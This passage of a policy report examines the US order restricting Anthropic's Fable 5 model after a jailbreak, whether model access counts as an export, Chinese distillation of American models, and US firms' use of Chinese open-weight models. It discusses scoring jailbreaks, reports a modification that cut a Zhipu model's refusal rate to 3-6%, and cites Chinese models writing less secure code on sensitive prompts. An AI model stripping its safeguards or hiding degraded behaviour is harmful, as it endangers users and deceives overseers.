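| Capability gain | The output helps even experts do more than existing tools allow | Unlocks |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many tasks or targets | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little effort or skill with AI models to use it | None |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Diffusion |

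CNAS's fourth axis, depth, covers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also when the model carries out long tasks by itself. The difference matters for a model like Fable because an autonomous attack takes many steps and a safeguard can interrupt any of them. Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent of this axis.

On Anthropic's scale, capability gain counts for more than the other axes. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding gets a 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

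By this logic, Amazon's finding would probably also score 0, since Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same things. A government that accepted the scale and the test results could not have used the jailbreak to justify the June order. Officials have reason to be careful about adopting a measure that a company drafted while defending its own product, even if the scale is sound.

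The draft allows assessors to raise the provisional level but not to lower it, which gives some protection against a company that wants to play down a finding. It gives less protection in the choice of comparison, because whoever decides which existing tools count largely decides the capability score. Measuring capability relative to existing tools can also hide a growing danger. If another company released a model with Fable's abilities and no safeguards, the capability gain from a Fable jailbreak would drop to zero even though attackers had become more capable.

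CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA do the assessment, reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on models from across the industry. In June, that test would have addressed the main factual dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department without relying on Anthropic's results or anonymous officials.

### Objections at home and abroad

On June 14, two days after the order, security executives and researchers sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking them to lift the controls. Signature counts in press reports range from 42 to more than 100 because people kept adding their names. The signatories worked at companies such as Adobe, Sophos, Zoom and Nvidia. They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Many of them work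 for companies that could use Fable or Mythos, but they are also experts in defending networks.

Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut off their access to an American model in one evening. Fortune (2026) reports that European politicians called the shutdown a wake-up call. At the G7 summit in France the following week, with Trump in the room, Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" on AI regulation.

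The order also conflicted with the administration's plans for exports. In July 2025 Trump created a program to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, with faster license reviews for the companies selected, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) explains. An allied ministry that builds its services on such a package needs some assurance that the model will remain available, and Lutnick's letter gave it a reason to ask for a local copy or a second supplier.

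Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He contrasted the order with BIS's willingness to license powerful chips for China in exchange for a share of the proceeds. The administration could reply that it can limit chip sales, while a public model with broken safeguards is available to everyone. But neither Lutnick nor BIS has published a standard that would explain both decisions.

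Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asks whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They requested answers by June 26.

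Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had concluded before June 12. That is the most important gap in the government's account, because the only public description of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic and is favorable to the company.

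Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments can review an application to sell a few hundred chips, but they did not have to sign off on a worldwide control on a model.

Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government would get the next AI company to cooperate if the June 2 framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers do not follow the framework. A developer can still decline to share a model before release, but it risks a letter from BIS like the one Anthropic received.

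## Whether using a model is an export, and what should replace the order

No court has decided whether using an AI model is an export, but Jeffrey Kessler assumed an answer when he told Congress in July that BIS had tools to limit the spread of AI models. Export law applies to exports, and Anthropic's customers send a question and get text back while the model stays on a server, so it is doubtful that anyone has exported the model.

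Rozenshtein distinguishes between government control of a model's weights, of particular answers that could be dangerous, and of any use of the running model. Broader controls have less support in existing law.

### Weights, dangerous answers and ordinary use

The law is clearest on weights, a copyable file that lets anyone with enough computing power run the model. Sending them to a server in Frankfurt would be an export in the ordinary sense. Giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is probably a deemed export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts. But customers never receive the weights, so a license requirement for weights alone would have left Fable 5 online.

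Existing rules could also control dangerous answers. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Since 2022 they have controlled technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections, though they exempt reporting flaws to people who can fix them. If Fable wrote a new working exploit for a customer in Beijing, the answer itself might need a license.

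Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter instead put the license requirement on the two models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter named no controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use. A control on answers would have let Anthropic keep both models running, since most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. But the company would have risked a violation each time its classifiers missed an exploit, and even unintentional violations can bring civil penalties.

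The June order required Anthropic to get a license before a foreign national could use either model for any purpose, even proofreading a letter. Of the three controls, Lutnick therefore chose the one with the weakest legal support, which was also the only one that would have taken the models away from foreign customers.

### The two laws in the letter

Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, including a deemed export, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, and a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1).

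Section 744.22 requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is meant for military-intelligence work in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, among others. Paragraph (b) also lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of such use.

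The section fits the June order badly. It concerns particular users in particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national in the world, including paralegals in Canada. Lutnick also did not say what military-intelligence work the models would be used for. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says Commerce has typically sent "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

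The government can argue that the risk required a broad order. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS's finding some factual basis. Anthropic also could not check users' nationality, so a narrower ban on Chinese and Russian intelligence officers would not have stopped one who lied. But that problem does not explain why the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, since the company knew who they were.

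Section 4817(b)(1) looks like a better match. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, it concerns emerging technologies essential to national security and allows interim controls such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an "is informed" letter does. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, as Dawn reported.

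The same sentence, however, limits the power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets out a process that includes public notice and comment and requires officials to consider whether export controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. That question would have been difficult for officials in June, because Anthropic said a Chinese model could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had shown.

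Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived, which left no time for public comment on the model itself. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked whether his department had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. The government could argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait months for comments. A court might sympathize, but it would have to explain away the words about identification.

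### What a reply reveals

The government can rely on either provision only if Anthropic sent the item abroad or released technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. Under the EAR, a release happens when someone learns the technology or code by inspecting an item or receives it in speech or writing.

A Fable customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review finds support in a 2016 rule for the view that the customer's use is not a release. BIS explained in the rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and said that potential access to technology is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. On that reading, being able to question a model indefinitely still doesn't reveal how it works.

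BIS's old opinions on cloud computing also favor the customer. Mayer Brown counts three on remote access, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the agency's website in June. Even the November rule on rented chips requires a license for the chip. If remote use were already an export, BIS could have required a license for the use itself.

Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that it would be unnecessary if BIS already had authority over remote use. This evidence is weaker, because legislators also write bills to remove doubt about existing powers.

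Another argument compares models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule, so an American company can let a foreign employee in Texas use the object code of a controlled program, even though a skilled engineer might work backward from it to something like the source. Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a release just because someone could copy the model through its answers.

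The analogy is useful only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. But a customer in Toronto doesn't need the analogy, because they receive only the model's reply.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could invoke an exemption for widely disseminated software. That seems less promising because, although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, nobody outside the company's control could get a copy to pass on.

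### How the government could defend the order

The government's most promising legal argument is based on Fable's replies. Their text does cross the border, and giving someone controlled technology in writing is a release. If some replies contained controlled attack code, some uses of Fable were exports. Officials could add that after the jailbreak nobody could predict which uses would be exports, so they had to stop them all. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need this kind of preventive justification, which would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. Harvard Law Review objects that replies nobody has requested yet are again only potential access.

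Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a transfer because of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. This argument has some merit, since a laboratory that copies enough of a model's abilities may not need the weights. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so limits on heavy users would address it without cutting off everyone else.

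One can also argue that the old opinions dealt with a different kind of service. A company that rents a server brings its own program and expertise, whereas someone who asks Fable for an exploit may get expertise they never had. BIS can change its interpretation as technology changes, but it would have to persuade a court that it had really done so. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation only if the reading reflects considered judgment. A letter to one company that contradicts three published opinions would be unlikely to qualify.

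Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology and because it is cautious to stop a possible export before settling the technical merits. That caution is a good reason for Congress to give an agency emergency powers, but it doesn't establish that ECRA gave BIS this power.

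Lutnick could also have used Section 744.6 of the EAR, which would have avoided much of the problem. That section restricts what American people and companies may do in support of foreign military intelligence, according to a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the agency's controls to such activities. Support can include a service, so BIS would not have had to show that Anthropic exported anything. It could have required a license to serve particular customers it suspected of working for Chinese or Russian intelligence, but it could not plausibly have used the section to cover everyone else.

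Sanctions have similar limits. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), protects trade in "informational materials", and Fable's answers may qualify. IEEPA also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

On the public evidence, Commerce probably exceeded its authority by requiring a license for ordinary use. It could have controlled the weights, or specific kinds of attack code, with much less legal risk, but neither control would have required Anthropic to take Fable offline.

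### The control on weights, ECCN 4E091

BIS did once write a control for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule's ECCN 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. For scale, 10,000 H200s running at full speed on 16-bit numbers would need about 117 days to do that many:

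10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 989.5 trillion operations per second) = 10.1 million seconds

Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed, so they would take longer.

Commentators disagree about when this control ended. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) correctly wrote in late June that BIS was not enforcing the entry, 4E091. The entry was still in the regulations on the day Lutnick sent his letter.

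| Date | Status of ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with a later deadline for compliance |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce says it will not enforce the rule, two days before that deadline |
| May 12, 2026 | Congress's audit office finds that the rule is still legally in effect |
| June 12, 2026 | In the regulations but unenforced when Lutnick writes to Anthropic |
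| November 19, 2026 | BIS removes the entry |

Commerce caused some of the confusion. It published two versions of its May 2025 announcement, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. In January 2026 it told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that it had only begun the process. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule would remain in effect until Commerce completed a formal rulemaking. It also found that Commerce should have submitted its decision not to enforce the rule to Congress for review.

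The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in November that it had never enforced the rule. Until then, companies had to decide how closely to follow requirements that were formally binding. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transfers of model weights against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company accused of a violation could argue that it had relied on Commerce's announcement, which would make a prosecution hard to win.

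Entry 4E091 was legally available in June, although the Harvard Law Review treats its loss as a reason why Commerce could not have put the models on the control list. But using the entry would have required Lutnick to enforce one part of a rule that his department had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and it would not have stopped any customer from using Fable.

The control list has had no entry for AI model weights since November 19. Rules on particular users and uses still apply, so a company cannot legally send weights to Chinese military intelligence if it knows who the recipient is. But BIS has removed the model control with the firmest legal basis, while Kessler has left open the possibility of more letters like the one Anthropic received, which have a much weaker basis.

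### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic had the most obvious reason to challenge the order but negotiated instead. The known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, D.C., and asked the judge to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also signaled it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

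Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA. Its argument that Fable and the model's answers are protected informational materials relies on IEEPA, which Lutnick had not invoked. Its claim that ECRA does not cover access to a hosted model was a greater threat to the government's case.

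The case would have faced obstacles before a judge reached that question. Because ECRA limits court challenges, Legion had to argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its authority. The government could also have argued that the order bound only Anthropic, and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans. Legion would have answered that Anthropic had no other way to comply, and that the order covered Legion's Canadian staff in any case.

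The court never ruled on the order because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case "was never just about Legion" and called for clear, enforceable rules, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next company to receive such a letter may also have difficulty getting a decision, since an order that lasts 18 days can end before a judge considers it and still do serious commercial damage.

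### What should trigger a control

People who want to replace the June order disagree about what should make a model subject to control. Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two approaches in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether a model gives an adversary something that other tools do not. A dangerous ability is enough to justify control under a capability-based approach, even if several other models have it.

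Anthropic defended Fable on the basis of incremental risk, saying that weaker models could find the same flaws. On the capability-based view, its comparison tests were irrelevant. Hoefer gives that view more credit than many critics of the order do, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late.

Capability-based controls would cover far more models, though, because nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. They are also easier to run, because an agency has to test only the model under review, not keep up with everything available worldwide. Hoefer expects agencies to drift toward the broader approach because it is convenient, whether or not it is better. He wants the government to publish a standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

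### A law on releasing frontier models

Days before the June letter, Amodei had called for a lasting government power over frontier models. His essay, as quoted by Rozenshtein, said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find to present unacceptable risks. S&P Global reported that after the shutdown, Anthropic repeated its support for such a power, but only if it was exercised through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

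Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to act if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off. He wants meaningful standards and a defined process. Kessler told the House in July that he expected the government to write more rules on releasing models, though he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

A law governing model releases would address the danger better than export law does. A jailbreak that helps a hacker in Moscow also helps one in Ohio, but an export control applies only to the one in Moscow. A statute could cover both, and it could leave harmless foreign customers alone until there was evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

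The main objection is that officials could use a power meant for blocking dangerous models to punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic when Lutnick sent his letter, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Amodei asked for protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such protections would need to include assessors whom the government cannot replace at will and a court that can review the evidence quickly, neither of which ECRA provides.

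Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the proposal. It can handle months of outside testing more easily than a small competitor can, so a licensing law might protect its market position. That is a reason to limit the requirement to models with unusually dangerous abilities, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Exceptions by user, country or capability

Others would keep export controls but narrow them. Lutnick's June 26 list did this by exempting approved organizations. Exceptions for specific users are the easiest kind to enforce, because Anthropic knows which organizations it sells to.

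Its weakness is that the government decides which organizations get access. A bank on the list gets the best defensive tools while its smaller competitor waits, and an organization left out may not know why. The terms of the letter that Reddie quotes also mention "foreign national employees" but not contractors, whom many companies rely on for security work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers can give foreigners access to a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or automated agent that passes on their requests. A listed company would have to find every such tool and agent.

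A control based on the user's country would follow section 744.22 more closely than the June order did. BIS could require licenses for users in China, Russia and the other countries named in that section, but not for customers in Canada or Britain. Such a control would still face the objection that using a model is not an export. It would also be easy to evade, since a user in Shanghai can appear to be in Singapore with a virtual private network (VPN), or buy access through a company in Singapore.

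Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could narrow controls by capability using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS used the category in 2020 for AI software that analyzes satellite images. Once officials identified which technical features of a model worried them, they could publish an entry that applied to every developer. This would address the complaint that Commerce singled out Anthropic, and other laboratories could check whether their own models were covered.

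It is hard to define which models to control in a way that lasts. BIS can measure a chip's processing power from its specifications, but a model's abilities depend on its safeguards, the tools attached to it and the user's skill. A score that only the most dangerous model reaches in June may be matched by a dozen ordinary ones by December. Listing a model's technology also would not settle whether answering a user's question exports that technology.

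### No export controls on hosted models

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. A hosted model has no shipment to follow, and its customers sign up with little more than an email address. R Street adds that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking Fable a question and sending the answer to a foreigner.

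If that is right, the government should leave hosted models out of export law. Foreign customers could then rely on American models without worrying that Washington might withdraw them overnight. R Street also warns that the June order gives any later administration a tool to use against a company it finds inconvenient, without having to show actual harm.

R Street's argument is more convincing for individuals than for organizations. A determined person can evade a nationality check. But every request to a hosted model goes through its developer, which can block access. Anthropic cut off access worldwide in less than five hours, and two weeks later it could restore access for a specific list of organizations. BIS has no comparable way to switch off an Nvidia server that someone has moved to Shanghai.

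Open access also depends heavily on developers' judgment. The framework Trump ordered on June 2 is voluntary, so a company could refuse to show officials a dangerous model before releasing it. Without export controls or a new statute, the government could do little more than try to persuade the company not to release the model, and it could not undo an attack the model had already helped carry out.

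## Copying by distillation and the spread of Chinese open-weight models

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still lose some of its advantage, because a competitor can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. American officials say Chinese companies have been using this technique, called distillation, on an industrial scale. Meanwhile, American companies are downloading Chinese models and building products on them, and US export controls do little to limit either practice.

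### What a model's answers pass on

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions, and a developer trains a "student" model to give similar answers. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the student gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. For a single token, the error that training tries to reduce is:

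error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's token a 10% chance, the error is 2.3. Raising the chance to 80% cuts the error to 0.22. After training on thousands of answers, the student also does better on questions nobody asked the teacher.

The most useful answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because the student can learn a method from them as well as a result. The student does not acquire the teacher's weights, design or training data, or any abilities that the questions did not draw out. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, concludes that distillation can transfer selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

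One of those papers shows how little computing power the copying takes. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so if the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would need:

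6 × 72 billion × 21.5 million tokens = 9.3 × 10^18 operations

That is about 2.6 hours of work for a single H200 at top speed. But Alibaba had first trained its Qwen2.5 models on as many as 18 trillion tokens, more than 800,000 times as many as in this example. Chip controls barely affect the distillation step, since the teacher runs on chips in American data centers and only text crosses the border. But the controls do make it harder to build a good student model before distillation and to run it for millions of customers afterward.

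### The accusations of September 8

The US government's most detailed public accusation is a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on September 8, 2026. The agencies wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of how these companies develop AI.

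| Company | When | Some of the American models named | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
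| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, work as an agent |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions with proxies called "transfer stations", which resell access to American models. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

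The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but include no logs or account records that an outsider could check. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but that wouldn't explain why the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025.

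Moonshot could have used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, as claimed, but only in the final stages of training. Large models take months to train, and Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total, before and after the June shutdown, when Moonshot released K3 on July 16.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the amount covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

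American companies had already made similar accusations. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts. Caixin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the accused companies, strongly supported the government's investigation.

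SecureWorld points out that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness and present no direct evidence that it directed the campaigns.

### What Beijing answered

China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told reporters on September 9 that she had not read the specific reports, and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In a longer response the same day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations have "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to a translation of the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The spokesperson called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models.

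The comparison is weak when a Chinese developer's license permits such use, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The ministry says some American companies impose unfair terms on users, including broad geographic restrictions, but that doesn't rebut the charge that Chinese companies broke those terms.

The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Beijing did not address the allegations against each company or the account of how the companies routed their requests. Published research also makes a blanket denial difficult. Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper does not show that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts or worked on the scale the agencies allege.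 Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### Why distillation is hard to stop

The three agencies asked American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. For example, a developer could give correct answers but show less of the reasoning. The agencies do not want developers to tell these customers about the change, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. SecureWorld warns that an honest business with heavy usage could get worse answers without knowing why.

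Limits on individual accounts would not be enough. Anthropic's February figures come to an average of about 670 exchanges per account:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts = 667

A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that number within weeks. Developers therefore have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions. Stricter identity checks would make it harder to open thousands of false accounts, but legitimate foreign customers would face them too.

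Sanctions would not necessarily cut off access either. Z.AI was already on the Entity List when it allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude, and a listing probably does not restrict a model's ordinary replies. Sanctions could still hurt a company's finances or its dealings with American suppliers. In July, US officials threatened investigations and sanctions over Kimi K3. The threats led to the Chinese government's first direct response to that accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. China has since threatened countermeasures if the US acts.

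Congress could create a specific offense, but it would first have to define the prohibited conduct. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither Chinese nor American law defines distillation clearly enough to act on, which is why American companies have lobbied rather than sued. A law against using false identities to collect a model's answers would be easier to write than a law against distillation itself, which developers everywhere use to make smaller versions of their own models.

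Some American companies fear a broad definition of illicit distillation. On July 24, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized data collection. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since companies that run their own need chips. But the distinction is sound, and the three agencies also described distillation as a legitimate research technique.

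### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. US Commerce officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

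All three of Reuters' sources on this question are anonymous, and the amount of data involved does not settle it. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, less than 0.1% of the 18 trillion used for Qwen2.5. Distilled data therefore cannot have replaced most of the training. But a small set of excellent examples can have a disproportionate effect, especially in teaching a model to reason or write software after its general training.

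Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American developers get better at detecting and blocking extraction, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His argument suggests a partial test of whether distillation is the main cause of China's progress. If it is, Chinese models should improve more slowly once companies lose access to new American ones, though nobody can test this while the transfer stations still work. The Shanghai researchers worried that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

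The broader explanation is more convincing on the published evidence. Distillation probably saved Chinese companies time and money on particular skills, but they still needed capable base models, good engineers and large numbers of chips.

### American products built on Chinese models

Chinese developers give away the weights of many of their own models. An American company that downloads them is importing technology, so the EAR, which govern exports, do not apply. Other laws could apply, including those that give the Commerce Department separate powers over foreign technology in American networks. The department used those powers in 2024 to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

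On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published an investigation of this practice. They give three examples, which IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
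- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

In the part of the report covered by Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairs did not allege that any of the three broke the law. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include their use. Downloads give a better idea of the scale. Over the preceding year, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository. However, download counts are an imprecise measure of use, because a download may be for a student's experiment or for a product with millions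 of users.

### The chairs' security argument

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs think a model could be harder to remove because companies can adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin.

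They also accuse Beijing of deliberately pursuing this dependence, quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made much the same argument in reverse, saying he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, announced the findings in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

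The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Network equipment often depends on its maker for updates and repairs, but a company can keep running a downloaded model whatever its developer does. The committees acknowledge that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of data going directly to China. DoorDash estimated that it would take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Dependence would matter more if a company needed each new version. The chairs report that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

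Hidden behavior is a separate risk that remains even when the model runs on American servers. The chairs cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Ordinary tests rarely include such topics, so a company may not notice the problem. Companies therefore have good reason to test the code a model writes before using it for sensitive work, though the danger is much smaller for a customer-service assistant.

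The chairs also warn about attackers. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Modifications costing an estimated $4,400 reportedly cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Criminals could still download such a model anywhere, even if American companies were kept from using it.

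According to Bot Mutiny, the twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal agencies' systems and their contractors' work, with a few waivers, and from the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, from which Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot. Most private companies could keep using Chinese models. That seems more sensible than a general ban, because the risks of a support assistant and a power plant are so different.

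### Price, customization and the American alternative

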